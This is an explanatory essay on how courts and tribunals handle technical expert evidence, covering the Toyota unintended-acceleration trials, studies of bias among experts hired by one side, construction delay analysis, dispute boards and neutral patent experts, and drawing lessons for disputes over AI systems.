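| Safeguard | How it worked | Why it could miss the death of Task X |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copies of data | The software stored important values twice and compared them | There was no second copy of the list of live tasks or of the throttle command |
| Fail-safe modes | The software cut engine power when it detected certain faults | All five modes were inside Task X and died with it |
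| Watchdog timer | The timer restarted the processor unless the software regularly checked in | The software could keep checking in after most tasks had died |
| Monitor chip | A second chip compared brake signals with the main processor's | The comparison detected the fault only when the driver pressed or released the brake |

The monitor chip could still stop the acceleration in many cases. If Task X died while the driver's foot was off the brake, pressing the brake would normally reveal the mismatch, and the chip would close the throttle about a fifth of a second later. But if the driver was already touching the brake when the task died, the chip would not close the throttle until the driver released the brake completely, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car.

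The brakes might not stop the car either. They used vacuum from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot, and pumping them with the throttle open could use up that vacuum. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) cites NHTSA tests in which holding a car against a fully open throttle took an average of 175 pounds of force on the brake pedal without the vacuum, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with it. Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering, was the plaintiffs' other software expert at the Oklahoma trial.

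An inspector would probably find nothing wrong afterwards. Restarting the car would also restart Task X, and most diagnostic fault codes could not be recorded while it was down. The 2005 Camry's event data recorder stored no pre-crash data, and NASA found no way to capture the software's state. A clean inspection was therefore equally consistent with a failed task and with a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal. Newer cars record much more, though the parties may dispute who holds the data, as they did after a fatal Tesla crash.

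### The Oklahoma trial

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when she lost control of its speed. The car ran down the exit ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died, and Bookout spent five months recovering. The rear tyres left skid marks of about 150 feet and 25 feet, which the plaintiffs attributed to the parking brake.

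Toyota's lawyers suggested that Bookout had pumped the accelerator by mistake and found the brake too late. Its software expert, Ashish Arora, said that no realistic fault in the electronics explained the crash, and that the fail-safes would have caught any realistic failure.

Barr reached his opinion partly by eliminating other causes. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspections had found no mechanical problem, and Schwarz had described an alert driver who was using the brakes. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped sooner with its throttle closed. Barr concluded that Task X had more likely than not stopped running without the safeguards detecting it, but he could not say with certainty which software defect was responsible.

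The plaintiffs' lawyer, Graham Esdale, thought the skid marks had done much to win the case, because Toyota could not explain them away. The marks are good evidence that Bookout was trying to stop, but weaker evidence about the software. The parking brake could leave the same marks whether a dead software task or a misplaced foot was holding the throttle open, so Barr needed the other evidence to rule out pedal error.

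The jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013 (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*). It awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's estate, and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". That finding allowed the jury to consider punitive damages, but Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum first.

The verdict has much less value as a technical finding than Fraser's judgment on Horizon. A jury does not publish its reasoning, so nobody can check which parts of Barr's evidence it accepted. The case then settled before an appeal court could examine the question. Koopman reported in September 2014 that this was still the only case about the throttle software to have gone to trial. Courts had put the remaining federal trials on hold, and hundreds of claims were being settled. Toyota still denied that its electronics were at fault.

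### What a federal judge would not let Barr say

Earlier in October 2013, a federal court in California had ruled on much of the same expert evidence in a different case. Ida Starr St. John said she stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school in Georgia, and it shot forward when she took her foot off the brake. The car crossed the school grounds and hit a brick column at the gymnasium. She died before the trial but had already given recorded testimony.

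In American courts, a claimant has to prove both general causation, that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, and specific causation, that it caused the harm in this case. Federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable and relevant enough for the jury to hear. Judge James Selna applied these rules to sixteen motions to exclude experts in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013).

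Selna let Barr explain task death in general, including how memory corruption might cause it and why the results could be unpredictable. He did not let Barr discuss the death of Task X specifically, because that theory did not fit St. John's account. Under Barr's theory, the throttle freezes at its current angle when Task X dies. A car waiting at a stop sign has its throttle almost closed, so freezing the throttle there would not make the car leap forward.

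Selna also barred Barr and the other software experts from telling the jury that a software defect had caused the crash. They had reliably identified many possible causes, but he held that without a more specific defect they could not close the gap between "mere possibility and a reasonable certainty of cause".

One specific bug might have closed it. Carl Muckenhirn, another of the plaintiffs' experts, found a sequence in the code that he said could move the throttle from idle to wide open (84 degrees). He accepted that the sequence could be tested, but nobody had tested it, apparently because he had found it so late. Selna excluded all evidence about it.

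The judge was more lenient about faults that nobody could realistically test. With 24 tasks that can each be alive or dead, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, and the effect of each also depends on what the car is doing. The judge therefore let Koopman testify that passing all the pedal and throttle signals through one converter was unsafe, although Koopman had not reproduced a failure of the converter. Whether a fault can be tested would also matter in an AI case. If the developer has kept the inputs and the model version, a court may well expect an expert to rerun that version on those inputs before blaming the model.

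Selna nevertheless let St. John's claims for defective design and failure to warn go forward. He predicted that Georgia's highest court would let a claimant prove a design defect by circumstantial evidence, without identifying the exact fault. He relied on an earlier case about a tyre that had burst and destroyed the part that might have shown the defect. Toyota's software had likewise left no trace of a fault to examine. If jurors believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, they could infer that the car had malfunctioned, and the experts' evidence would help them judge whether its design was to blame.

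So the jury in St. John's case would have heard from Barr only that the software could fail, while the Oklahoma jury heard that it probably had failed. The difference is partly because Bookout's car was already moving, so its throttle could have been open when Task X stopped running.

### Whether the software caused Bookout's crash

In December 2016 an engineer who had studied Barr's testimony and slides published a critique of his case. The engineer argued that nearly all complex software contains bugs, so finding many in Toyota's code did not show that any had caused the crash, and that a jury without technical training could hear a long list of defects and assume that one of them must be responsible. The engineer thought that the trial evidence did not support the Task X theory and that the jury had probably got it wrong. The engineer, whose company later worked for several carmakers,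 had not seen the source code.

The monitor chip is a serious problem for Barr's theory. If Task X died before Bookout touched the brake, her first press should normally have closed the throttle. If it died while she was braking, her foot would usually have been off the accelerator, so the throttle should already have been nearly closed. The theory therefore seems to require either that the task happened to die just as she moved from one pedal to the other, or that a further error opened the throttle.

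Barr answered at least part of this. He compared memory corruption to a ricocheting bullet, and said that a single event could both kill Task X and change the throttle command. He thought the monitor chip's check was not completely reliable. He also cited research finding that many drivers who pump their brakes never fully release the pedal, so the check might not have worked for Bookout. These replies make the theory possible, but they do not show how likely such a combination was.

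Koopman's 2014 defence of the plaintiffs' case, written before the critique, relied more on the size of Toyota's fleet. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year, and if each runs an hour a day, one year's production runs about 157 million hours annually. He assumed 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours for each chip, which gives about 31 faults a year. Toyota's 35 million miles of road testing could easily have missed failures that rare.

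His calculation is a good reason to build better safeguards, but it does not show what happened to Bookout. It counts dangerous faults of every kind, and the existing fail-safes would catch some of them. Only a fraction of the rest would affect Task X or the throttle command at a moment that could cause a crash. A tribunal would also need to know how often drivers press the wrong pedal and then sincerely insist they were braking. NASA thought nobody could estimate this accurately from the available data. Worden had failed to compare Horizon's bugs with other causes of the same shortfalls, and in the Toyota cases neither side had the figures for such a comparison.

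The public argument about Bookout's crash also has no neutral participant. Barr and Koopman were the plaintiffs' experts, Arora was Toyota's, and the critic went on to work for the industry. NASA had no client in the litigation, but it had not examined this crash, and some of its information about the software was wrong.

A simple log might have done more than another expert to settle the matter. If the car had recorded which tasks were running, investigators could have checked whether Task X was running before the crash. Selna pointed out that the log could also have helped Toyota, because a record showing no software failure would have supported its defence.

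## Construction arbitration and whether experts favour the side that pays them

In the Horizon and Toyota cases, each side hired its own experts, who mostly reached conclusions that helped the side paying them. Payment may have changed what the experts believed, or the lawyers may have chosen experts who already agreed with their client's case. Construction arbitration is a good place to examine this because its tribunals often hear opposing technical experts, and lawyers have tried several ways to keep them impartial.

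Construction disputes also look a lot like AI disputes, because several organisations may have contributed to one failure, as a model's developer, an operator and a tool supplier might when an AI system fails. For example, the I-35W highway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the designers had made some of the connecting plates about half as thick as they should have been. The bridge stood for 40 years with those plates, then fell after alterations had made it heavier, on a day when a contractor had piled materials on the deck.

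Engineers Ireland's *The role of technical engineering experts in construction disputes* uses the Minneapolis bridge collapse to separate two jobs an expert may have, judging whether a design was adequate and finding the cause of the failure. The design was inadequate from the day the bridge opened, but the bridge fell only when extra weight overloaded its thin plates.

### Two answers from the same records

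Many construction claims are about delay. A contractor that finishes late usually owes the owner an agreed sum for each day, except for days of delay that the owner caused. The tribunal must therefore decide when the contractor would have finished if the owner had caused no delay. Nobody can observe that, so each side hires a delay analyst, who models the project from its schedule and site records. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a guide that many English-speaking practitioners use, describes six methods for this analysis.

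Suppose a building can open only when both its lifts and its cladding are ready, and each should take 100 days. The owner approves the lift design 30 days late. Separately, the contractor's cladding arrives 20 days late.

| Scenario | Lifts ready | Cladding ready | Building opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Day 100 | Day 100 | Day 100 |
| Owner's delay only | Day 130 | Day 100 | Day 130 |
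| Contractor's delay only | Day 100 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Both delays (what happened) | Day 130 | Day 120 | Day 130 |

The contractor's analyst uses the Protocol's "impacted as-planned" method, which starts from the original plan and adds the owner's delay. The opening moves from day 100 to day 130, so the owner caused 30 days of delay. The owner's analyst uses the "collapsed as-built" method, which starts from what happened and removes the owner's delay. The late cladding would still have delayed the opening to day 120, so the owner caused only 10 days. If the contract sets damages at £10,000 a day, the contractor owes nothing under the first method and £200,000 under the second.

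Both analysts used the same records and calculated correctly. They disagree because the two delays overlap. The building opened 30 days late, but applying the first method to each side would give a total of 50 days of delay, and applying the second would give 10.

The tribunal needs a legal rule for overlapping delays, and more engineering evidence would not provide one. The parties can write the rule into their contract. In *North Midland v Cyden Homes* (2018), the English Court of Appeal upheld a clause that denied the contractor extra time where its own delay overlapped with the owner's.

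A tribunal may also reject both experts' methods. In *White Constructions v PBS Holdings* (2019), a judge in New South Wales thought an outsider could not understand the reports of the two delay experts. He brought in his own specialist, decided that neither expert's method suited the case, and turned to the evidence of what had happened on site.

An AI expert could make the same mistake. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a wrong dose. The operator's system prompt contained an error and a supplier's database returned an out-of-date record, and either fault alone would have produced the same wrong dose. An expert who adds the bad prompt to a working system will blame the prompt, but one who corrects the prompt in the failed system will still get the wrong dose and conclude that the prompt wasn't to blame. A tower can't be rebuilt to test each combination of faults, but if the model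 version and the inputs survive, the experts may be able to run the AI system many times with both faults, with each fault alone and with neither. The tribunal would then see that the faults overlapped, though it would still have to decide who pays.

An expert can also favour a client without lying, through the choice of method. In *Unsticking Litigation Science*, Beerdsen (2025) contrasts evidence prepared for lawsuits with research in the social sciences, where many published results failed when other researchers repeated the work. Social scientists responded by limiting "analytical flexibility", the freedom to choose among methods of analysis. Beerdsen argues that litigation has not caught up.

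### The experiment on hired experts

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether being hired by one side changes an expert's opinion. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tests that courts use to assess sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score offenders' files for pay. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned.

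The job was a deception, as Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes, and only four experts guessed the truth. Each expert spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who said he was working for either the prosecution or the defence. The researchers had randomly assigned half the experts to each side. All the experts then scored the same offenders from the same files.

The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with an effect size, or *d*, of up to 0.85. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no allegiance effect.

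The bias was greater on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which leaves more to judgement, than on the Static-99R. The checklist asks the evaluator to decide, for example, whether an offender is superficially charming, while the Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and earlier convictions. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives effects of 0.55 to 0.85 on the checklist and 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R. Most or all of the Static-99R differences were small enough to be due to chance.

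On the 40-point checklist, the prosecution's experts scored the main cases about three points higher on average than the defence's. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. The prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs, but ordinary disagreement should produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent.

Studies of real trials had already found that experts' scores favoured their own side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that those studies could not show whether the experts had changed their views after being hired or the lawyers had picked sympathetic experts. In the experiment, lawyers did not choose the experts, so the gap must have arisen after the experts learned which side they were on.

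In real cases the choice of expert adds to the problem, and experts influence that choice by deciding which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Nine per cent would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, while none refused only the defence. The nine per cent opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for any side.

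Commercial experts take sides too. *Expert Asymmetry*, a study of ten years of American securities class actions, found that almost all experts worked only for plaintiffs or only for defendants. The defendants' experts had more prestigious academic backgrounds and charged at least 36 per cent more per hour. In construction arbitration, lawyers interview candidates and may discuss their preliminary views before hiring them. Schellenberg Wittmer's *Expert Evidence In Construction Disputes* (2025) recommends involving an expert early, partly so that counsel can plead the case knowing that "the expert's evidence will be fully supportive".

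Short also describes an earlier study of 23 Texas trials, in which the gap on the psychopathy checklist was 1.03, larger than in the experiment. Lawyers' choice of experts may explain the difference. But experts in real cases also spend much longer with the lawyers, and each side may show its experts different material.

Some participants in the experiment showed no bias, and Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that most people in the field try to be objective. When the researchers sent participants their results, the experts generally thought other kinds of expert were the ones at risk, with public employees suspecting private practitioners and older experts suspecting younger ones. An expert can therefore sincerely sign the statement of independence that the IBA rules require and still be biased.

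### Whether engineers would do the same

Later experiments have found weaker or less consistent effects, even among psychologists. McAuliff and Arter gave 100 specialists in witness suggestibility a police interview with a child. The experts' planned testimony favoured their own side only when the interview had no glaring faults, and their ratings of the child's accuracy did not depend on who had hired them. The title of Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, might lead a reader to expect flaws to have the opposite effect.

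A German experiment also found bias in what experts noticed more than in what they concluded. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 people with training in credibility assessment to evaluate an allegation of child abuse. Participants were told that they had been retained by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, although the result was close to the usual threshold for significance. But participants working for the defence picked out more of the evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. Many participants were still students, and only some had ever testified.

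Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments that used the same case materials. One team produced an allegiance effect by giving participants letters from the prosecution or the defence, but the other team tried the same method and did not produce the effect. The effect is therefore less reliable than the 2013 experiment alone suggests.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned delay analysts or software engineers to a side. The closest evidence on commercial work comes from accounting. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is a *d* of about 0.37, less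 than half the largest effect among the psychologists. But the auditors never met a client or had to defend a conclusion, so they were also under less pressure than the psychologists.

Experts on computer evidence can be biased too, though the best-known experiment varied what they were told about the case, not who paid them. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror asked 53 examiners to search the same computer file for evidence of a leak. Examiners given information suggesting the suspect was innocent found the fewest of the 11 traces the researchers were looking for. No examiner found all 11, and even examiners with the same background information often disagreed. Someone reading an AI agent's logs does similar work, so a party could bias the search by explaining its theory of the case first.

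In another experiment, incompetence caused more error than allegiance did. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, recruited 580 members of scientific societies, about half from the physical sciences, and asked them to work for the prosecution, the defence or an undisclosed side. In the case they were given, facial recognition software had identified a defendant as having used a stairwell. Ten per cent of the people in the building had used it. The software correctly flagged 99 per cent of them but also wrongly flagged 11 per cent of everybody else. The participants had to estimate the chance that the defendant had really used the stairwell.

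Among 1,000 people, the software would flag 99 of the 100 who used the stairs and 99 of the 900 who did not, so the probability that a flagged person used the stairs is 50 per cent. Before receiving any help, 88 per cent of participants got this wrong, and those with more education or consulting experience did no better. Participants working for the prosecution made somewhat larger errors than those working for the defence. Hiding from participants which side they were working for did not make their answers more accurate.

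Engineers probably show some allegiance effect, but nobody knows how large it is. The two psychological tests suggest that it would be small when an expert reads a version number from a log, and larger when the expert chooses a method of delay analysis or decides which of a model's answers count as failures. Training may reduce it. Ponemon (1995), in *The Objectivity of Accountants' Litigation Support Judgments*, found less side-taking among accountants who had both relevant experience and stronger ethical reasoning.

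### What arbitration users think

People who use arbitration know about these problems and mostly want to keep party-appointed experts anyway. In a 2012 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, 43 per cent thought experts were more effective when the parties appointed them, and 31 per cent preferred appointment by the tribunal. In Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *BCLP Arbitration Survey 2021* (2021), 96 per cent said it was important for parties to have the right to rely on their own experts, though someone who prefers tribunal-appointed experts could also agree with that.

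Of the 2021 respondents, 44 per cent were expert witnesses, who had their own interests. Those interests cannot explain why 96 per cent agreed, because even if everyone who disagreed came from the other 56 per cent, about 93 per cent of that group would still have agreed. They might explain why 52 per cent opposed greater control over party-appointed experts. If all the expert witnesses opposed it, only about one in seven of the other respondents would have had to oppose it too.

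Ninety-three per cent also said a tribunal should give little weight to an expert who breaches the duty of independence. Only 21 per cent thought that disclosing lawyers' communications with experts would make experts more objective. These are opinions, and arbitrators cannot know how often a biased report misled them if they never saw one corrected. The more recent article by Schellenberg Wittmer, which draws on an arbitrator's experience, describes similar practice. Tribunals rarely appoint their own experts, because supervising them takes time and the parties fear that the expert will in effect decide the case. The arbitrator also thinks a lone expert in a new field may promote their own theory and ignore other valid ones. That seems a serious risk with AI, where researchers still disagree about how to explain a model's behaviour.

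### Remedies for allegiance

Telling experts about their duties may not be enough to prevent bias. Reading about an expert witness's duty did not reduce it in Short's second experiment, although with 38 participants the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. In the German experiment, Otzipka and Volbert had half the participants compare rival explanations in a grid, and that half showed as much allegiance as the others.

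Joint statements help by making disagreements visible. Schellenberg Wittmer says that experts from the same field can fairly quickly find out why their conclusions differ, and that they often set out their positions side by side in a table. In a similar exercise in the experiment by Wong and colleagues, a panel of 12 scientists discussed the stairwell problem anonymously, and all of them reached the right answer by the second round. But when other participants saw the panel's answer in advance, their average error fell by only about 3.5 percentage points, so many of them evidently kept their own wrong answers. Opposing experts in a real case have clients, so they may find it harder to agree than the panel did.

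Lawyers and judges have studied concurrent evidence more than the other remedies. In a speech, the president of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal (2006) described a widespread view that expert evidence took too long and that experts tended to be partial. The tribunal had recently asked its members, and the lawyers and experts who took part, about their experience of concurrent evidence, and most were positive. But the tribunal had selected suitable cases for the procedure, and nobody heard the same cases in the ordinary way for comparison.

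The main English review, the Civil Justice Council's *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), has the same weakness. It drew on a court pilot, interviews and surveys. According to the law firm Stewarts, it concluded that concurrent evidence improved the quality of expert evidence, focused it on the real dispute and saved court time. Judges said that the time was saved mainly in the trial itself. Elliott's *Hot-tubbing* found little evidence that the procedure had made litigation cheaper, one of its original aims.

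The courts changed their rules in response. Edmond, Ferguson and Ward, in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, describe the changes as an attempt to steer courts towards hot-tubbing led by the judge. The research behind the changes shows that many participants like the procedure, but not that it makes experts less biased or judges' decisions more accurate. An expert may well exaggerate less when a rival can object at once, but by then they have usually written a report and have a position to defend.

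A tribunal can also exclude a report. In *Dana v Freudenberg* (2021), an axle manufacturer sued its supplier over seals that leaked. During the trial, the English judge stopped the supplier from relying on its technical experts. They had visited the supplier's premises without the manufacturer's experts and received information that the manufacturer's side did not have. The supplier's staff had also dealt with them directly and commented on their draft reports. Dr Worden's undisclosed conversations with a Fujitsu engineer in the Horizon case raised a similar problem, but that judge criticised his evidence without excluding it.

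The risk of having an expert excluded gives lawyers a strong reason to control contact between experts and a client's engineers. That risk is lower in arbitration, where Schellenberg Wittmer says tribunals exclude a party's expert only in highly exceptional circumstances. Exclusion also depends on someone discovering the contact, and it cannot address a bias that began with a proper 15-minute briefing. Excluding one side's experts mid-trial may leave the judge with a one-sided account of a difficult technology.

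The arbitrator Klaus Sachs proposed changing who instructs the experts. Under the protocol he published with Nils Schmidt-Ahrendts after a 2010 conference, each party gives the tribunal a short list of candidates and comments on the other side's list. The tribunal picks one expert from each list and appoints the two as a team to work from the same instructions and write a joint report. The parties can comment on a draft and question both experts at the hearing.

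The Sachs protocol removes private briefings and the experts' direct dependence on one side for payment. Having two experts also reduces the risk that one person's favourite theory will dominate. But each party can still fill its list with sympathetic names, and the experts may guess who nominated them. Nobody seems to have tested the protocol experimentally, and the German study offers only indirect evidence. Participants working for the court fell between the two sides in the evidence they selected, but the differences from each side were not statistically significant.

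For an AI dispute, the protocol would work best if the team also had to agree on its tests before running them. This would remove much of the flexibility that Beerdsen describes.

### Dispute boards

On some large construction projects, the parties appoint a standing dispute board of neutral specialists before anything goes wrong. The board usually has one or three members, whom both sides choose and pay. The 2017 standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, provide for such a board at the start of the project. Its members visit the site regularly, read progress reports and can give informal advice if both parties ask. If a dispute arises, the board normally has 84 days to decide it. The parties must comply with the decision straight away, but either can object within 28 days and take the dispute to arbitration.

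A board has often seen the work in progress, so it depends less on rival reconstructions. Both sides pay its members, so it has no single client, but the members have some interest in keeping both sides content. They may also be reluctant to find that a problem began with their own earlier advice.

The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes the boards, has reported that about 98 per cent of disputes referred to a board never reach arbitration or court. This figure probably overstates what boards achieve. Most construction disputes settle anyway, and if 90 out of 100 would have settled without a board, boards account for at most eight of the 98. Owners who pay for a board are also likely to be well organised and keen to avoid a fight, and satisfied users may be more likely to report their results. A party may also accept a bad decision because arbitration would cost more than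 the sum in dispute, so a high rate of acceptance does not show that boards find the right cause.

A fairer test would compare otherwise similar projects with and without a board. For example, if a road authority required boards on all contracts above a certain value, researchers could compare contracts just above the threshold with those just below it.

A long AI deployment could justify a board if enough money depended on it. Suppose a health service buys a diagnostic system for five years. The board could decide at the start which logs the parties must keep, and have a fixed set of test cases run whenever the supplier changed the model, the system prompt or the settings. If performance fell in the third year, the board would have dated results from before and after each change. Testing each change as it arrived would also have made it easier to separate the effects of the three overlapping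 changes behind Claude Code's decline.

The board would need members who could keep up with the technology, and the parties would have to pay them even in quiet years. That makes little sense for a small customer such as PocketOS. Like arbitrators, the board would have no power over companies outside the agreement, so if the diagnostic system ran on another company's model, that company would have to sign too.

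## Patent disputes: court-appointed experts, technical judges and neutral inspectors

Patent courts have made more use of neutral experts than construction tribunals, which mostly hear experts hired by the parties. Some patent courts employ engineers as judges, and Japan's can send a neutral expert into a company's factory.

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, and an owner who sues often has to prove how a competitor's secret process works. According to the Japan Patent Office's *査証制度の創設* (2020), a commentary on Japan's 2019 patent reform, infringement is tempting and easy to commit but hard to discover. For example, anyone can buy a glass bottle, but they cannot tell from it which chemical the factory washed it with. Someone harmed by an AI system has a similar problem, because they can see its answers but not its system prompt or weights. Most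 of these people are customers, though, so a developer has less reason than a patent defendant to fear that they will use its secrets to compete.

### The court's own expert in the United States

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a US federal judge appoint an expert, whether or not a party asks for one. The judge can ask the parties for names but may choose someone else. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath before and during the trial. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares that the judge sets.

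Few judges had used the rule, according to a survey begun in 1988 and reported in *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993). Of the 431 judges who replied, 86 had appointed an expert, and 45 of those had done so only once. Yet 87 per cent of those who answered a second question thought such experts could help in some cases, and more than half named patent cases.

The researchers asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty said that few cases needed such an extraordinary step, and 39 mentioned respect for the adversarial system. Fewer mentioned the difficulty of finding someone neutral, the problem of paying them, or discovering too late that they needed help. The parties seldom suggested an appointment.

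One judge in the survey had to decide whether a proposed school for disabled children stood on an earthquake fault. Well-qualified experts for the two sides flatly disagreed, and the defendants had refused access for tests that might have settled the question. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved their case, but he reopened the evidence after the trial and appointed an expert. The expert recommended specific tests, which the court ordered and which ruled out the danger. The order for tests probably mattered as much as the expert's neutrality, since the parties' experts had not had that data.

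The best-documented appointment in a technology case was of an expert on damages. Oracle sued Google in 2010, claiming that the Android operating system infringed its patents and copyrights in Java, a programming platform. Oracle's expert valued a licence at between $1.4 billion and $6.1 billion, while Google said it owed nothing, or at most about $100 million. The judge, William Alsup, thought the jury needed an independent economist, and his *Memorandum Opinion Regarding Rule 706 Expert* (2011) describes how he found one.

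The lawyers could not agree on a candidate from the local district, so Alsup let them look elsewhere. They jointly proposed two people, and he questioned both at a conference before appointing James Kearl of Brigham Young University. A volunteer lawyer helped the parties draft Kearl's instructions and handled his bills, which the two sides split equally. Kearl's job was to give evidence to the jury, not to advise the judge in private.

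When Kearl delivered his report in March 2012, both sides attacked it. Google objected to his opinion that the few items in dispute were worth as much as a licence for the whole portfolio of mobile Java technology. Kearl compared Google to someone who buys a 100-page magazine for a single page that is worth the full price to them. Alsup (2012), in *Order Regarding Daubert Motions Against Dr. James Kearl*, struck out two of Kearl's three reasons. The hypothetical licence that experts must assume would have covered only what Google infringed, so Google would have paid the price of the whole portfolio for a small part of it.

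Oracle objected to about $700 million of expenses that Kearl had subtracted from Google's Android revenue. He had taken the figures from Google's expert, who had relied on Google's accounts, without auditing them, and on interviews with a Google analyst. Alsup let the figures stand for the time being, provided that Google's witnesses could vouch for the accounts at trial. A neutral expert who accepted an AI developer's logs without checking them would be open to the same objection.

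Kearl later testified for Samsung in a separate lawsuit against Apple. Samsung's phones use Android, and Google had agreed to cover part of Samsung's defence, so Oracle argued that Kearl had allied himself with Google. Alsup (2015) kept him on in *Order Denying Oracle's Motion to Disqualify Rule 706 Expert*. Kearl had valued only features of Apple's products and had given no opinion on Android, and Google had not paid for the part of the case in which he testified.

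The neutral economist never testified on damages, because in May 2016 the jury decided that Google's copying was fair use, which the law permits. By then Oracle was claiming $9 billion, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2016). The Supreme Court finally sided with Google in 2021, so nobody found out whether the economist's evidence would have helped the jury.

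### Advisers and judges with technical training

In England the Patents Court can appoint a scientific adviser to help the judge understand the technology. Under the rules for court assessors, the court tells the parties whom it proposes to appoint, and they can object. They get a copy of any report the assessor writes but cannot cross-examine the assessor. Before hearing *Kirin-Amgen*, a 2004 case about genetic engineering, the House of Lords took introductory seminars from an Oxford biochemist with the parties' agreement. Such appointments are rare, partly because several English patent judges have science degrees and the court gives them the most technical cases.

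Germany has gone further and made engineers and scientists judges. The Federal Patent Court decides challenges to the validity of patents, normally in panels of three technical judges and two lawyers, all with equal votes. The court must tell the parties early which points it considers important, which gives them a chance to correct a technical misunderstanding before the hearing. The losing side can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, where all the judges are lawyers. Other courts decide whether somebody has infringed a patent. Their judges are also lawyers, and they can appoint experts.

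The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers much of the European Union, keeps a pool of technical judges from different fields. Its local panels start with three legally qualified judges and can add a technical judge at a party's request or on their own initiative. Many of the technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys, which has raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Part-time judges with AI expertise would raise the same concerns if they also consulted for developers.

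China's specialised intellectual property courts, which opened in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2014, use technical investigation officers. These officers can question the parties with the judges' permission, help to inspect evidence and sit in on the judges' deliberations, but they have no vote. Each officer gives the judges a signed opinion on the technical facts. Under rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2019, this opinion is confidential, so the parties cannot see or rebut it. They can object to an officer who has a conflict of interest, and the judges remain responsible for the findings.

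There is little good evidence on whether technically trained judges reach better decisions. Reversal rates are a poor measure because a reversal shows only that two courts disagreed. In Germany, it means that lawyers disagreed with a panel made up mostly of engineers. Comparing Unified Patent Court panels with and without a technical judge would also be misleading, because more technical cases are more likely to get one. In the United States, David Schwartz's 2008 study of appeals over the meaning of patents found no sign that judges with more experience of such appeals did better. Experience differs from scientific training, but the result is a reason not to assume that specialists make fewer mistakes.

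### Japan's neutral inspector

Japan first considered a system modelled on Germany's, in which a court-appointed expert enters the accused company's factory, examines the evidence and reports to the court. Managing IP's *Japan* reports that the plan stalled because companies feared losing trade secrets. Parliament adopted a version with more safeguards in 2019, and it took effect in October 2020. The law firm Nishimura & Asahi expected the new system to help in cases about manufacturing methods, products that are not sold publicly, and software whose operation is hard to verify from documents alone.

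The Tokyo District Court, which hears many of these cases, explains the procedure with invented examples in its guide *査証手続の運用に関するＱ＆Ａ* (2020). In one, a patent covers washing glass containers with a liquid that contains a certain chemical, at a spray pressure of at least 0.08 megapascals. The defendant says its liquid does not contain the chemical and its pressure never exceeds 0.05 megapascals. The patent owner has offered to check the process under an agreed arrangement, but the defendant has refused.

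The patent owner can ask for an inspection only after filing its lawsuit. It has to show that:

- the inspection is necessary to prove a stated fact
- there is good reason to suspect infringement
- it cannot get the evidence in any other way
- the burden on the defendant would not be excessive.

It must also specify what the inspector should find out and how. "Measure the spray pressure during washing" would be specific enough, but a general request to look around the factory would not.

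If the court agrees, it asks both sides about conflicts of interest and then chooses an inspector, who may be a lawyer, a patent attorney or an academic. Either side can challenge the choice. The inspector can enter the factory, ask questions and demand documents. If the order allows it, the inspector can also run machines, take measurements or do experiments. The defendant and its lawyers may attend. The patent owner and its lawyers have no legal right to attend, though they may be able to raise points with the inspector at a meeting beforehand.

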